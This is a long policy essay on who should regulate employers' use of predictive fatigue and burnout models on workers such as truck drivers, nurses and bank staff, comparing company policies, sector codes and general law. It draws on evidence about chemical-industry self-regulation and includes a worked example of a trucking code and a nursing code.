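A bank that ignores these principles faces no penalty. In the presentation *Anthropocentric approach to AI*, Malvolti, a vice-president of UNI Europa Finance, explains that transnational negotiations of this kind don't produce legally binding agreements. National unions and employers have to turn the principles into contracts. The signatories promised a full evaluation towards the end of their 2025–2026 work programme. The evaluation would be informative only if it counted the banks that changed a contract or stopped using a tool, since nearly any bank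 could truthfully report that it supports the principles.

One advantage of the soft approach is that banks in many countries, with very different labour laws, could accept the same text without first agreeing on penalties. A union in a country with weak rules can then ask its employers why they won't put into a contract what their own European association has signed.

### What made these rules possible

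Union strength, scarce skills, the risk of a catastrophe and an active regulator could each explain why these workers got protection. A rough comparison shows that no sector needed all four:

| | Union strength | Hard to replace | Errors can kill many people | Regulator concerned with the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline pilots | High at most large airlines | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it regulates the data programme |
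| NBA players | High | Extremely | No | No |
| UPS drivers | High | Less so | Rarely | Yes, for road safety |
| European bank staff | Varies by country | Varies by job | No | Yes, but mainly for financial risk |
| Warehouse workers | Often low | Rarely | Rarely | General safety inspectors |
| Care workers | Varies, often low in home care | Nurses more than assistants | Rarely, but patients can die one at a time | Yes, mainly for quality of care |

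All of the binding rules on employers in these examples protect workers with strong unions. The clearest comparison is between UPS drivers and Amazon's delivery van drivers, who do similar work on the same streets and so pose about the same danger to the public. UPS drivers have a contract that bans recording in the cab. Amazon's drivers mostly work for small contractors without such a contract, and have faced punishment for what AI cameras detected. The companies differ in other ways too, but crash risk can't easily explain the difference in rules.

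The risk of catastrophe can strengthen or weaken workers' privacy. In aviation, it led regulators to protect flight data, because they needed pilots to be honest about errors, but it also led them to require medical examinations that many pilots fear. The difference seems to depend on whether regulators see a problem as something the whole system can learn from or as a defect in one person. If an employer treats exhaustion as a defect in the worker, workers will probably keep quiet about it, as pilots do about their health with medical examiners.

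The four sectors here were chosen because they have rules, so comparing them can't show what causes such rules. Hospital doctors, for example, are hard to replace, and their errors can kill, but this hasn't given them a general right to keep burnout scores from their employers.

Warehouse workers have few of these advantages. Most can be replaced after a short training period, and their fatigue mainly endangers themselves and their colleagues. But their large number of injuries has sometimes persuaded lawmakers to act. Since 2022, a California law has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing and banned quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the bathroom. Workers who think a quota has broken these rules can request 90 days of their own speed data. The law doesn't regulate fatigue scores, but it shows that a sector without strong unions can get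 binding rules on performance data.

Some care workers have more bargaining power than others. Hospitals struggle to replace nurses, and many nurses have a union. Home care assistants are also in short supply in many countries, but they work alone in clients' homes, which makes them hard to organise, and tight public budgets often keep their pay low. The shortage doesn't help them much if their employers can't or won't pay more to keep them.

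Both groups can argue that protecting them also protects patients. Nurses in California used this argument to win minimum staffing levels, which hospitals have had to meet since 2004. Hospitals could use the same argument to justify compulsory burnout scores. Nurses would then have to insist on the separation that pilots have for flight data, in which a trusted person, not the manager, holds the individual results.

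## Company policy, sector code or general law

Pilots and UPS drivers have rules because a regulator or a strong union insisted on them. It is still undecided who should write the rules on predictive models for nurses, miners and warehouse staff. Each employer could write its own policy, each industry could adopt a sector code, or legislatures could set the same rules for everyone. A country can combine these options, so the practical problem is deciding which matters to settle at each level.

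### The case for sector codes

The argument for sector codes has five premises:

1. General guidelines are too abstract for an employer to apply.
2. Many employers, especially small ones, lack the expertise to work out the details themselves.
3. An employer that does so and accepts the cost can lose business to one that doesn't.
4. Workers change employers, and data about them may follow.
5. Risks differ so much between industries that one set of details can't suit them all.

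If all of this is true, each industry should settle the details itself and apply them to every employer in it.

General guidelines are abstract. An instruction to be fair, for example, doesn't specify which gap in error rates a hospital should look for. The CDC summary calls for guidelines that better fit particular industries, and adds that very little detailed guidance exists on how to evaluate the risks of a workplace AI system. Sector guidance is rare even in health care. *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* reports that 4 of 50 countries had issued ethical guidelines on AI specifically for health and 10 had issued guidelines for all sectors, while 19 had none. These guidelines concern AI in health systems generally, so they probably contain little about employers scoring their staff.

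Koch, Shayboun and Kifokeris (2024), in *AI Risks*, compared the EU's guidelines on trustworthy AI with how a large building contractor in Sweden works. They were developing a model to learn from the contractor's accident records, and interviewed 12 people there, mostly safety engineers and safety representatives. The guidelines call for "full and effective self-determination" for people who interact with AI. But in most companies managers plan the work and others carry it out, so workers' autonomy is already limited without AI. The guidelines also call for a just distribution of benefits and costs, while companies routinely treat groups of employees differently according to how much value they seem to add.

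The people who build predictive models often don't work out the ethical details. Koch and colleagues found that 10 of 11 articles from 2023 on AI for accident prevention didn't mention ethics, and the other touched on it briefly. They also cite research on engineers who consider their own role neutral and leave moral questions to managers or politicians. The details therefore go unsettled if politicians issue broad principles and leave the rest to engineers.

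The Swedish study shows that someone has to adapt general guidelines, but it doesn't show that an industry is the right body to do so. Banks and hospitals also have hierarchies and unequal treatment, so guidelines that conflict with how a building contractor operates for these reasons will conflict with how most employers operate. The study also covers only one company, which was chosen for convenience and had no AI system in use.

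The premise about expertise is easier to defend. Fiegler-Rudol and colleagues found that concrete guidelines for governing AI in everyday work remain underdeveloped, and that the cost of equipment and training is a particular problem for small firms. Suppose a proper test of a fatigue model costs €60,000. A haulier with 30 drivers would pay €2,000 per driver, and if 5% of them were exhausted, the test would include only one or two exhausted drivers. If 200 such hauliers shared a €300,000 test, they would pay €50 per driver, and the test would include about 300 exhausted drivers.

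Competition can also put a careful employer at a disadvantage. Suppose a night run sells for €400 and leaves a profit of €8. One haulier replaces flagged drivers and keeps paying them, which costs €200 each time. If this happens on 5% of runs, it adds an average of €10 to the cost of a run and turns the profit into a loss of €2, while a rival that ignores its flags still earns €8. The careful haulier may recover some of the cost through fewer crashes, but not necessarily enough to make up the difference. If every haulier had to replace flagged drivers, they could all raise their prices by 2.5% to cover the cost.

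An employer's policy can't bind a worker's next employer. If several hauliers buy cab cameras from the same vendor and a driver leaves one of them after a run of bad scores, the next haulier could already have those scores.

A mine and a hospital ward need different rules. A camera in the cab of a mining truck records only the driver, who could crush others by falling asleep, whereas a camera on a ward would also record patients. The available data also differ between workplaces. Rana and colleagues point out that retail workers might not use email much, so a burnout model that relies on messages would have little data to work with in a shop.

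Several reviews call for tailored frameworks, but they differ on what the frameworks should be tailored to. Fiegler-Rudol and colleagues come closest to calling for sector codes, since they want industry-specific guidelines combined with legislation and education. Rana and colleagues want regulation tailored to AI that monitors workers, whatever the industry. Armenteros-Cosme and colleagues want safety systems designed for farms, ships and emergency services, which concerns technology rather than ethics. None of the reviews tested whether industries with a code treat their workers better.

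### Where an industry is the wrong unit

Two of the reasons given for sector codes support general law at least as well. A law for all employers would also stop careless hauliers from undercutting careful ones. It would protect workers' data better, because the haulage code no longer covers a driver who moves to a warehouse job.

A duty to disclose test results belongs in general law because vendors sell to many industries. Koch and colleagues observe that mass-produced software dominates and that organisations end up adapting to it. A vendor that sells one burnout model to hospitals, banks and call centres might ignore three different codes, or stop serving a small industry. An industry can still use its buying power. The CDC summary says that certification of AI systems will succeed only with strong customer demand or a government mandate, and 200 hauliers that refuse to buy an untested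 camera create more demand for certification than one haulier does.

Industries also overlap. A supermarket chain runs shops, warehouses, trucks and an office, and a hospital's cleaners may work for an outside contractor. If the cleaning industry has a weaker code than hospitals do, a hospital could escape its own code by outsourcing the cleaning. Rules tied to a task, such as driving at night, avoid much of this problem because they can cover both a supermarket's drivers and a haulier's.

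Sector codes may also widen the gap in protection between workers. The binding limits on employers at airlines, in basketball and at UPS all protect people with strong unions. Home care assistants have little bargaining power, so their employers would probably write their code.

Some protections shouldn't depend on the industry. Aloisi and De Stefano argue for the same minimum workplace rights across sectors and technologies to close the gaps in EU law. Workers and their representatives would know which systems the employer uses, which data and criteria shape important decisions, and how the systems affect working conditions. Employers would have to assess the risks to equality, health, autonomy and collective rights before introducing a system and for as long as they use it.

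Their argument is convincing for basic rights. A bank clerk has as much interest as a train driver in knowing that software has scored them. The danger to passengers can justify sending an alert about the train driver, but not hiding it from that driver. Minimum rights shared by all workers still leave many details undecided. A right to human review, for example, doesn't specify how quickly a dispatcher must call a driver whose eyes are closing. A legislature that tried to write such rules for every job would take years and get many of them wrong.

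In *Politics by Automatic Means?*, Cole, Cant and colleagues (2022) aim to turn abstract principles into workable processes that shape a technology from the start. They argue that most guidelines on ethical AI interpret ethics narrowly as privacy, transparency, governance and non-discrimination. A warehouse could satisfy all four while openly and impartially using a model to set a faster pace for everyone. Cole and colleagues also say that principles are difficult to put into practice partly because organisations can end up interpreting ethics with no oversight. This criticism applies most directly to company policies, but it would also apply to a sector code that employers write alone, especially if it left out workload and targets.

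### How the chemical industry regulated itself

Many people fear that industries write weak codes to forestall law. Researchers have studied this problem closely in the case of Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, likewise found them only in industries that citizens and government distrusted or considered unsafe.

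Members of the association had to adopt more than 100 management practices, including ones on pollution, accidents and workers' health. But the programme set no targets for emissions. Each company chose its own goals and graded its own progress, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for breaking the rules by the time King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

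King and Lenox measured pollution using the emissions that US plants must report by law, weighted by each chemical's toxicity. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Members of the programme polluted more than other firms after adjusting for plant size and type of production, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the programme had no statistically significant effect in either direction.

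Over the same period, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. The association could truthfully have claimed great progress, even though firms outside the programme were improving at least as fast.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticised the earlier study for using unreliable production data and not adequately accounting for differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. To address these differences, they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would also enrol its plant in Louisiana. Using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that the programme didn't reduce pollution per employee on average. In some versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted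 air pollution by 7 to 9%, which is more than the average plant's yearly reduction of 6%.

The companies themselves benefited. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major crisis in the industry, and that this harm shrank after the programme began. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also cite a study of once-confidential industry documents that described the programme as a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

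The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used similar methods on 2,963 plants and found that the programme improved members' safety. The results probably differ because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. Sharing good practice may be enough when members already want the result.

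Hauliers lose money when drivers crash, so a voluntary code could help them learn from each other which predictive models give useful alarms. They gain much less from a rule that keeps drivers' sleep data from dispatchers, and some would profit from breaking it. A voluntary code is therefore most likely to fail on the rules that protect workers from their employer.

### Outside checks and real sanctions

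In 2005 the chemical association began requiring certification by an outside body. Critics had asked for this, but two studies of the years 1996 to 2010 found no clear effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* examines emissions from 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, examines accidents at 1,136 facilities. This may be because an auditor can confirm that a company has the right procedures without checking whether they change anything.

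The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities undergo third-party audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Without figures for comparable non-members, this doesn't show that Responsible Care caused the reduction.

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect members' reactors. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who concluded that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The federal nuclear regulator backs up the institute. Twice the institute passed its assessment to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

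King and Lenox infer that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can investigate individual firms. The comparison with the nuclear industry can't prove this, because that industry also had fewer companies and regulation limited competition between them. A haulage industry with thousands of firms competing on price looks much more like the chemical industry, so a haulage code would need real sanctions even more.

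The outsiders also need data. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with other firms only because the law required plants to report their emissions. No similar public record shows how many workers an employer's model flags or how many of them lose shifts. If general law required employers to report these totals to a regulator, anyone with access could compare companies that follow a sector code with those that don't, rather than rely on the industry's own description of its progress.

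### The defence of company rules

Some decisions will always fall to the individual employer. *AI Systems for Occupational Safety and Health* analyses the three fictional schemes used in the Swiss interviews under the European law in force before the AI Act. It concludes that the law left considerable discretion to the organisation using such a system. For example, the law didn't settle whether a chair that tracks posture would address back pain better than a change of schedule or tasks. The paper recommends assessing the social and human rights effects with the people concerned. *The Impact of Digitalization and Information and Communication Technology*, a review of digital technology and workplace safety, likewise asks organisations to define their own ethical policies.

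A company can change its own rules quickly. If it discovers a faulty sensor, it can revise its policy the same day, while the EU has just postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. But the company can drop a protective rule just as quickly, and it is most likely to do so when the rule becomes expensive.

Local knowledge is a better argument for company policy. Koch and colleagues needed the contractor's safety managers to help them make sense of its accident records, and found that years of reports didn't describe the accidents in enough detail. People writing a national code would probably not have discovered this.

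The same interviews show the limits of such knowledge. The prevailing view at the contractor was that accidents came from human error and workers' behaviour, and people rarely mentioned causes such as time pressure. A model trained on records with the same bias could learn to flag careless workers and overlook rushed schedules. Koch and colleagues conclude that listening to a system's future users doesn't guarantee it will work. They add that similar assumptions about workers exist elsewhere in construction. A sector code written only by the industry's safety managers could therefore repeat the mistake. As a partial remedy, *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a scoping review, suggests having workers and their representatives help design, test and oversee these systems. They are likely to know when a schedule is too tight.

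When companies set their own rules, they can also try different approaches. If one hospital sends fatigue scores only to nurses and another sends them to an occupational health service, others can learn which works better, provided both hospitals measure the same outcomes and publish the results, including the bad ones. Employers have little reason to publish a failure, so an industry or a regulator has to require it.

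### Which matters suit which level

Decisions should be made as close to the workplace as possible, with two exceptions. If the people deciding would profit from getting it wrong, the decision should move to someone who wouldn't. If they lack the evidence to get it right, it should move to a level that can collect enough. This gives roughly the following division:

| Level | What to settle there | Why |
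| --- | --- | --- |
| General law | Rights to information, explanation and human review; forbidden inferences; limits on passing scores to other employers; vendors' duty to disclose test results; reports on flags and their consequences | Workers need these in every job and after changing jobs |
| Sector code | Which conditions employers may predict for which tasks; how accurate a model must be for each response; who receives urgent alerts; joint tests | The answers depend on the work, and one employer rarely has enough cases |
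| Company policy | Whether to use a model at all; rosters and relief staff; pilots; limits stricter than the law or code | The answers depend on the site and may need to change quickly |

A general law would let both a truck driver in a mine and a nurse on a night ward see their fatigue scores and challenge a decision based on them, and would bar their employers from passing the scores on. A mining code might allow a cab camera to alert the control room when the driver's eyes close, while a hospital code might ban cameras on wards and let only the occupational health service see a nurse's score. Company policy would then set where the mine stations relief drivers and how the ward covers for a nurse who needs to rest.

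Accuracy is the hardest requirement to assign to company policy, a sector code or the law. A single legal minimum can't suit every action an employer might take when a model flags a worker, and an employer that sets its own minimum can choose whatever level its model already reaches. A sector code is a better way to set a minimum for each action, provided that workers' representatives help set it and someone outside the industry can enforce it.

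Some industries have no organisation that could write a credible code. For them, general law should set a strict default, such as a ban on giving managers individual fatigue or burnout scores. An industry could relax that default only by agreement with workers' representatives. The European banking declaration uses a similar default for health data, though without penalties. With a binding default, employers who want more freedom have to negotiate for it, and an industry gains nothing by delaying its code or writing a weak one.

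## Writing a sector code and making it binding

A committee writing a sector code for fatigue or burnout models can borrow parts of existing documents, but none is complete enough to copy. Italy's employment agencies, which hire workers and lend them to other companies, have had a code on personal data since 2024. Researchers in Australia have developed a scorecard for AI risks at work, and the engineers' association IEEE has a standard on employee data.

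### Who votes

Assolavoro, the trade association for Italian employment agencies, wrote their code. Its members account for about 85% of the turnover from agency work in Italy. According to the *Codice di condotta per il settore delle APL* (2024), Assolavoro discussed the draft with its members at several meetings and then posted it on its website for 30 days of public comment. Workers' organisations could comment but had no vote.

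A code on predictive models needs a more balanced committee, because employers can profit from weak rules. In one workable design, employers and workers' representatives hold five votes each, and a rule passes only with at least three votes from each side. With a simple majority, the employers could pass a rule that four of the five workers' representatives opposed.

One employer seat should go to a small firm and one worker seat to someone who represents agency staff, whose interests permanent workers might otherwise trade away. An occupational doctor, a statistician and the regulator can advise without voting. Vendors should answer questions and then leave, since they gain from any rule that requires their product.

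If a code needs support from both employers and workers, either side can veto it, but the workers' veto gives them very little leverage unless the law sets a strict default for sectors without a code. Where the law sets no such default, a neutral chair could break a deadlock after six months, but employers have to agree to that arrangement before they know how the chair will vote.

### Listing and grading the uses

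The committee should start by asking employers and vendors which models the sector already uses or plans to buy, and list them. Each entry should state the condition, the task, the data, who sees the result and what may follow. An entry that says only "fatigue camera" is too vague because it leaves out what an alert may lead to. The committee should also ask whether the system will push the pace of work beyond what people can manage, a question the Institute for Work & Health recommends asking at the start of a project.

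The Australian scorecard is a good source of further questions. Cebulla, Szpak and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence in the workplace*, with funding from the New South Wales government. They had found that organisations typically considered harm to workers only once a system was in use, when changing it may no longer be feasible, so the scorecard lists risks from the first idea onwards. For example, it prompts employers to weigh false positives against false negatives and to check whether data collection continues outside the workplace.

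Employers then rate each risk by its likelihood and its consequences, with five levels for each. This rating is the weakest part of the scorecard. The consequences for workers range from irritation to higher staff turnover, health care spending and compensation claims, but the scale omits death and serious injury. The scorecard also gives the same "medium" rating to an almost certain irritation and to the most severe consequence when it occurs only in exceptional circumstances. A trucking committee can't use this scale because it would rate a beep that almost certainly annoys drivers the same as a rare fatal crash.

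Cebulla and colleagues left trials of their scorecard in real organisations to future work. The safety inspectors they consulted thought that small firms wouldn't have time to use it, and doubted that it suited construction or manufacturing. None of the inspectors had yet come across an AI problem in a workplace, so they were judging from general experience.

A committee could keep the scorecard's questions and replace the single rating with two. One would rate the worst harm a false flag can do to a worker, and the other the worst harm a missed case can do to anyone. The committee could then sort uses into those that require only notice to workers, those that require specific safeguards, and those it bans. Any use that can cost a worker pay should require safeguards, even if it rarely does.

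The committee can borrow provisions on storing and deleting data from IEEE standard 7005 (2021), which covers how employers access, collect, store, use, share and destroy employee data, and includes metrics and criteria for conformance. IEEE also wants employers to have processes they can explain to workers in non-technical terms. *CAN/DGSI 100-6*, a Canadian standard from the Digital Governance Standards Institute, expressly includes data from vehicles that employees use, which makes it helpful for trucking. Both standards are free, so small firms can use them too.

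The IEEE standard excludes certification processes, success criteria and execution procedures from its scope. A haulier could therefore claim to follow the standard without anyone having checked. The standard is also about managing data, so a sector would still have to decide which conditions employers may predict and what they may do to a worker whom a model flags.

### Fixed limits, local choices and revision

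The code should set a fixed limit wherever an employer could save money by loosening it. It should specify which uses are banned, who can see scores, how long employers can keep data, how accurate a model must be and what flagged workers are paid. Each site can decide the rest, such as where drivers stop and who replaces them.

The code can fix the method for calculating how accurate a model must be and let the numbers change. Suppose a paid stop costs €40, and a driver whose eyes are really closing would otherwise have a 1 in 2,000 chance of a crash that costs €1 million. The stop then prevents an average loss of €500, so it is worthwhile if more than 8% of alerts are right (40 / 500). Now suppose a hospital pays €250 to replace a nurse for one night, and a night off is worth €100 to a nurse who is burnt out. The hospital spends more than the nurse gains even when the flag is right, so no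 level of accuracy can justify giving the night off. The figures are invented, and putting a price on rest is crude, but the two sides have to say which number they disagree about when they use the calculation.

The committee should review the code every two years, and either side should be able to demand an earlier review, for instance after a fatal crash or when vendors introduce a new kind of sensor. Under the Italian code, only the trade association can propose changes, although the body that monitors the code can report problems to it. IEEE standards can stay active for ten years without a revision, which is far too long for predictive models. A useful rule would let permissions expire unless the committee renews them, but keep bans in force. Employers who want to keep using a model would then have to collect evidence that it helps.

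### Two sectors compared

The entries in this table are a worked illustration. They don't come from an existing code, and a real committee might well choose differently.

| | Long-haul trucking | Hospital nursing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted purpose | Stopping drivers who are falling asleep; finding dangerous routes and rosters | Finding rosters that exhaust staff; offering nurses confidential help |
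| Cost of a missed case | A crash that can kill several people within seconds | An error that harms a patient, or months of illness for the nurse |
| Cost of a false flag | A late delivery and, without pay protection, lost wages | Stigma, worry about one's career and, if the nurse is sent home, a short-staffed ward |
| Who holds scores | The device in the cab; the dispatcher gets only urgent alerts, and the occupational health service sees repeated ones | The occupational health service; managers get only totals for large groups |
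| Permitted response | A paid stop after a confirmed eye closure; a confidential consultation after repeated alerts | A voluntary consultation; better rosters for the whole ward; individual changes if the nurse asks for them |
| Banned uses | Discipline, setting pay, tracking sleep at home, passing scores to other hauliers | Discipline, allocating shifts by score, cameras on wards, searching nurses' own medical records |

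The two columns differ mainly because of how much time there is to act. A driver whose eyes are closing has to stop within minutes, so someone outside the cab may need to know. Burnout develops over months, so a hospital loses little by waiting for a nurse to accept an appointment.

The side effects differ too. A truck can wait in a lay-by while its driver rests, but if a hospital sends a flagged nurse home, the patients still need care, and the remaining nurses have more work when they may be just as tired.

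The last ban for nursing would make no sense in trucking. Hospitals often treat their own staff, so the computer system that supplies data for a hospital's burnout model may also hold a nurse's psychiatric history. A trucking company normally has no such records on its drivers.

An exhausted nurse can also kill a patient, for instance by giving the wrong dose. This risk is a good reason to limit working hours strictly and to let nurses stop when they feel unsafe. It would justify urgent alerts to a manager only if someone had shown that a model can detect dangerous tiredness on a busy ward and that removing the nurse leaves patients safer.

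### A driver who says he is fine

Suppose a driver arrives at 9 p.m. for a night run. The haulier's model has flagged him as dangerously tired, based on his roster and driving hours. He says he slept well and wants to drive.

The trucking column doesn't cover this case, because it permits a stop only after the driver's eyes have closed at the wheel. The shift manager would have to improvise, so the committee needs another rule. The committee can find such gaps with little effort by testing cases like this before the vote.

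The driver's word is evidence, but he may misjudge his own tiredness or hide it to keep €100 in night pay. The flag is weak evidence too. Suppose 5% of drivers who start a night run are dangerously tired, and the model flags 70% of them and 10% of the other drivers. In 2,000 starts, it would flag 70 of the 100 tired drivers and 190 of the 1,900 others. So 73% of the flagged drivers (190 / 260) would not be dangerously tired.

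The new rule could be that a flag at the start of a shift permits the haulier to do only one thing, which is to ask for a ten-minute reaction test. Suppose the test fails 80% of tired drivers and 10% of rested ones, and that its errors are independent of the model's:

| | Tired | Rested | Share who are tired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, then failed the test | 56 | 19 | 75% |
| Flagged, then passed the test | 14 | 171 | 8% |

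If the driver passes, he is only slightly more likely to be tired than the average driver starting a night run, so he should drive. The cab alarm stays on, and the manager can plan an extra stop for the early hours.

If the driver fails, he doesn't drive that night but keeps his full pay, and the result doesn't go into his personnel file. The haulier also has to offer him a bed or a ride home, because someone too tired to drive a truck shouldn't drive a car either.

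Refusing the test is harder to deal with. The haulier can't let a driver work if he refuses, but if it always pays drivers who refuse, some might refuse whenever they want a night off. A reasonable compromise is to pay the driver the first time and offer him a confidential talk with the occupational health service if he refuses again.

The code should also protect a shift manager who followed the procedure from blame if a driver passes the test and then crashes.

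Of the 100 tired drivers, 44 would still drive, because the model misses 30 and another 14 pass the test. The haulier therefore still needs the cab alarm. If the model keeps flagging drivers on the same roster, the haulier should change that roster.

### Codes under data protection law

Article 40 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) lets associations write codes that specify how the GDPR applies to their sector. The data protection authority approves a code if it contains sufficient safeguards. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2019 on Codes of Conduct and Monitoring Bodies under Regulation 2016/679* (2019) explain the procedure. Their most important point, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, is that a code should do more than restate the GDPR.

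Only bodies representing employers or vendors that process data can submit a code, so a union can't submit its own. The European Commission can declare a code valid throughout the EU, but this doesn't oblige any employer to join.

Article 41 provides for independent monitoring bodies, which the authority accredits. The Italian code's monitoring body has three members. The trade association appoints one, an organisation representing jobseekers appoints another, and a joint training body appoints the third. Members serve for at most five years and can't be reappointed, which makes them less dependent on the agencies whose fees pay for their work. The body audits 20% of the participating agencies each year, so an agency can expect an audit about once every five years.

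Joining the Italian code is voluntary, and the heaviest penalty is exclusion from it. The authority can still fine an excluded agency for breaking the GDPR, but not for breaking a commitment in the code that goes beyond the GDPR. The code's rules on fully automated decisions usefully require agencies to tell people how the system works and how they regularly check it for errors and discrimination, but the rules don't set a minimum accuracy.

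The procedure can also be slow. Assolavoro announced its public consultation in November 2020, and the authority approved the code in January 2024, according to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Approvazione del codice di condotta per il settore delle Agenzie* (2024). Amendments need approval too, which is another reason for a code to specify a method of calculation instead of a number.

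The biggest obstacle for hospitals is that Article 41 doesn't apply to processing by public bodies, so these monitoring bodies can't supervise public hospitals. A GDPR code also covers only personal data, so it can bar a dispatcher from seeing a driver's scores but can't require the haulier to hire relief drivers.

### Agreements between employers and unions

A collective agreement can cover pay and rosters as well as data. In some countries, including France and Germany, the government can extend a sector's agreement to employers that never signed it, so a haulier can't escape the rules by leaving the employers' association. Extension is probably the best option for trucking where it exists, but many countries, including the US, have no general system for it. Such agreements also usually leave out self-employed drivers, and they may not cover foreign trucks passing through.

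The limits of data protection law still apply, as they did in the German works council case. Global Referral Group reports a similar position in Italy, where a union agreement can't make it lawful to monitor staff's web browsing indiscriminately. The data protection authority there fined an employer €84,000 for doing so.

Employers and unions can also negotiate at EU level and ask for their agreement to become law. In early 2009, HOSPEEM and EPSU, the European associations of hospital employers and public service unions, decided to negotiate about injuries from needles and other sharp instruments (HOSPEEM and EPSU, 2019). They signed an agreement that July, and *Council Directive 2010/32/EU* (Council of the European Union, 2010) made it binding ten months later. The directive's preamble links the safety of health workers to the health of patients, and the same argument would support a code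 on exhausted nurses.

This route depends on the European Commission agreeing to propose the law. In 2015, unions and employers in central government agreed on rules for informing and consulting civil servants, but the Commission refused to propose them. Six years after the agreement, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-928/19 P EPSU v Commission* (2021) confirmed that the Commission may refuse and that courts have only limited power to review its decision.

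The hospital sector isn't planning anything similar for predictive models. The *EPSU HOSPEEM Joint Work Programme 2026-2028* (2026) lists only a report and a joint conference as planned results on AI. EPSU and HOSPEEM also want to collect examples of how hospitals reduce the risks of night work. These examples could at least help a later committee decide which roster changes to require before a hospital uses a model to score nurses.

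### Licences and public contracts

A government can require hauliers to follow a code as a condition of their operating licence. This covers firms without a union, but it needs a basis in law. Regulators will also hesitate to close a company over a breach such as a dispatcher seeing a score, so the law should include smaller penalties like fines.

Public buyers can act sooner. A city could require the hauliers that carry its freight to follow the trucking code, and a health authority could pay for burnout software only in hospitals that follow the nursing code. Under EU procurement law, such conditions must relate to the contract, so the city could protect the drivers who work on its deliveries but not a haulier's whole workforce.

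Conditions on funding may be the most practical way to make the code binding in public hospitals, since the health authority already pays the bills and inspects the results. But the authority also wants to save money, so it might accept a cheap burnout model in place of more nurses.

### Signs that a code exists only on paper

- No employer had to change anything when the code took effect. The committee has then probably written down what everyone was already doing.
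- Nobody has ever faced a penalty, or a penalty costs nothing. If a haulier can be excluded from the code and keep all its customers, it has little reason to comply.
- Outsiders can't see what the monitoring body does. The Italian body is supposed to publish the list of participating agencies and its decisions to suspend or exclude them on its website, but the EDPB register of approved codes has listed that website as under construction.
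- Workers never complain, even though employers raise 10,000 flags a year and half of them are wrong.
- Auditors read a haulier's privacy policy but never log in with a dispatcher's account to see whose scores it can open.
- The review date has passed without a review, or the committee keeps renewing permissions without seeing any results.
- Drivers at the depot can't say who sees their alerts or whether they get paid when an alert makes them stop.
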